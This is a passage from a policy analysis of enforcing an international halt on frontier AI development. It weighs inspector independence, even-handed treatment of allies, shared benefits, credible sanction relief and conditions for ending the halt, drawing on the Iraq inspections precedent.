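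Inspectors' findings are less credible if the inspectors don't seem independent. The UN inspectors who worked in Iraq in the 1990s relied heavily on intelligence from member governments, and in early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to spy on Iraq. The reports damaged the inspectorate, and the Security Council replaced it later that year. The halt carries the same risk, because the coalition's technical body would depend on national intelligence agencies for much of its information and would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing. The inspected state would have to approve the inspectors, which might reassure it but would also give it a way to delay them.

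The treatment of allies may be the easiest feature to demonstrate. The draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country. If a coalition inspected American allies as often as China's partners and published where its inspectors had gone, third states could count the inspections on each side. The poor result for even-handedness in Hungary and Poland is a reason for modest expectations, although choosing between two kinds of report is very different from seeing an enforcer punish its friends.

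Shared benefits are harder to arrange for AI than they were for refrigerator chemicals. Under the halt, members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, but not the leader's best models. Sharing those models would better address the complaint about second place, but would also give more countries a system they might misuse or secretly try to improve. Sharing AI profits would avoid that problem, and Scher and Thiergart's scenario includes something similar.

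A promise to end a penalty reassures its target only if the enforcer means to keep it. In 1991 the Security Council promised to lift its ban on Iraqi exports once Iraq had completed its disarmament. American officials suggested at various times that sanctions would last as long as Saddam Hussein stayed in power, and in 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that they should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Iraq then had less reason to cooperate with inspectors, though it had been obstructing them for years. An enforcer of an AI agreement could avoid this by having the penalty end once inspectors certify compliance, without a further vote.

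The halt also needs an end, or the trailing country will see it as permanent second place. Under Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan summarises, the United States and China would agree in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matched the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Scher and colleagues instead set conditions for resuming, such as a field of alignment research with years of proven success and a broad consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. A fixed date protects the trailing country from an endless pause, but it arrives whether or not anyone has solved alignment. Conditions address the fear of catastrophe better, but somebody has to certify that they have been met, and the leading country could wait without falling behind.
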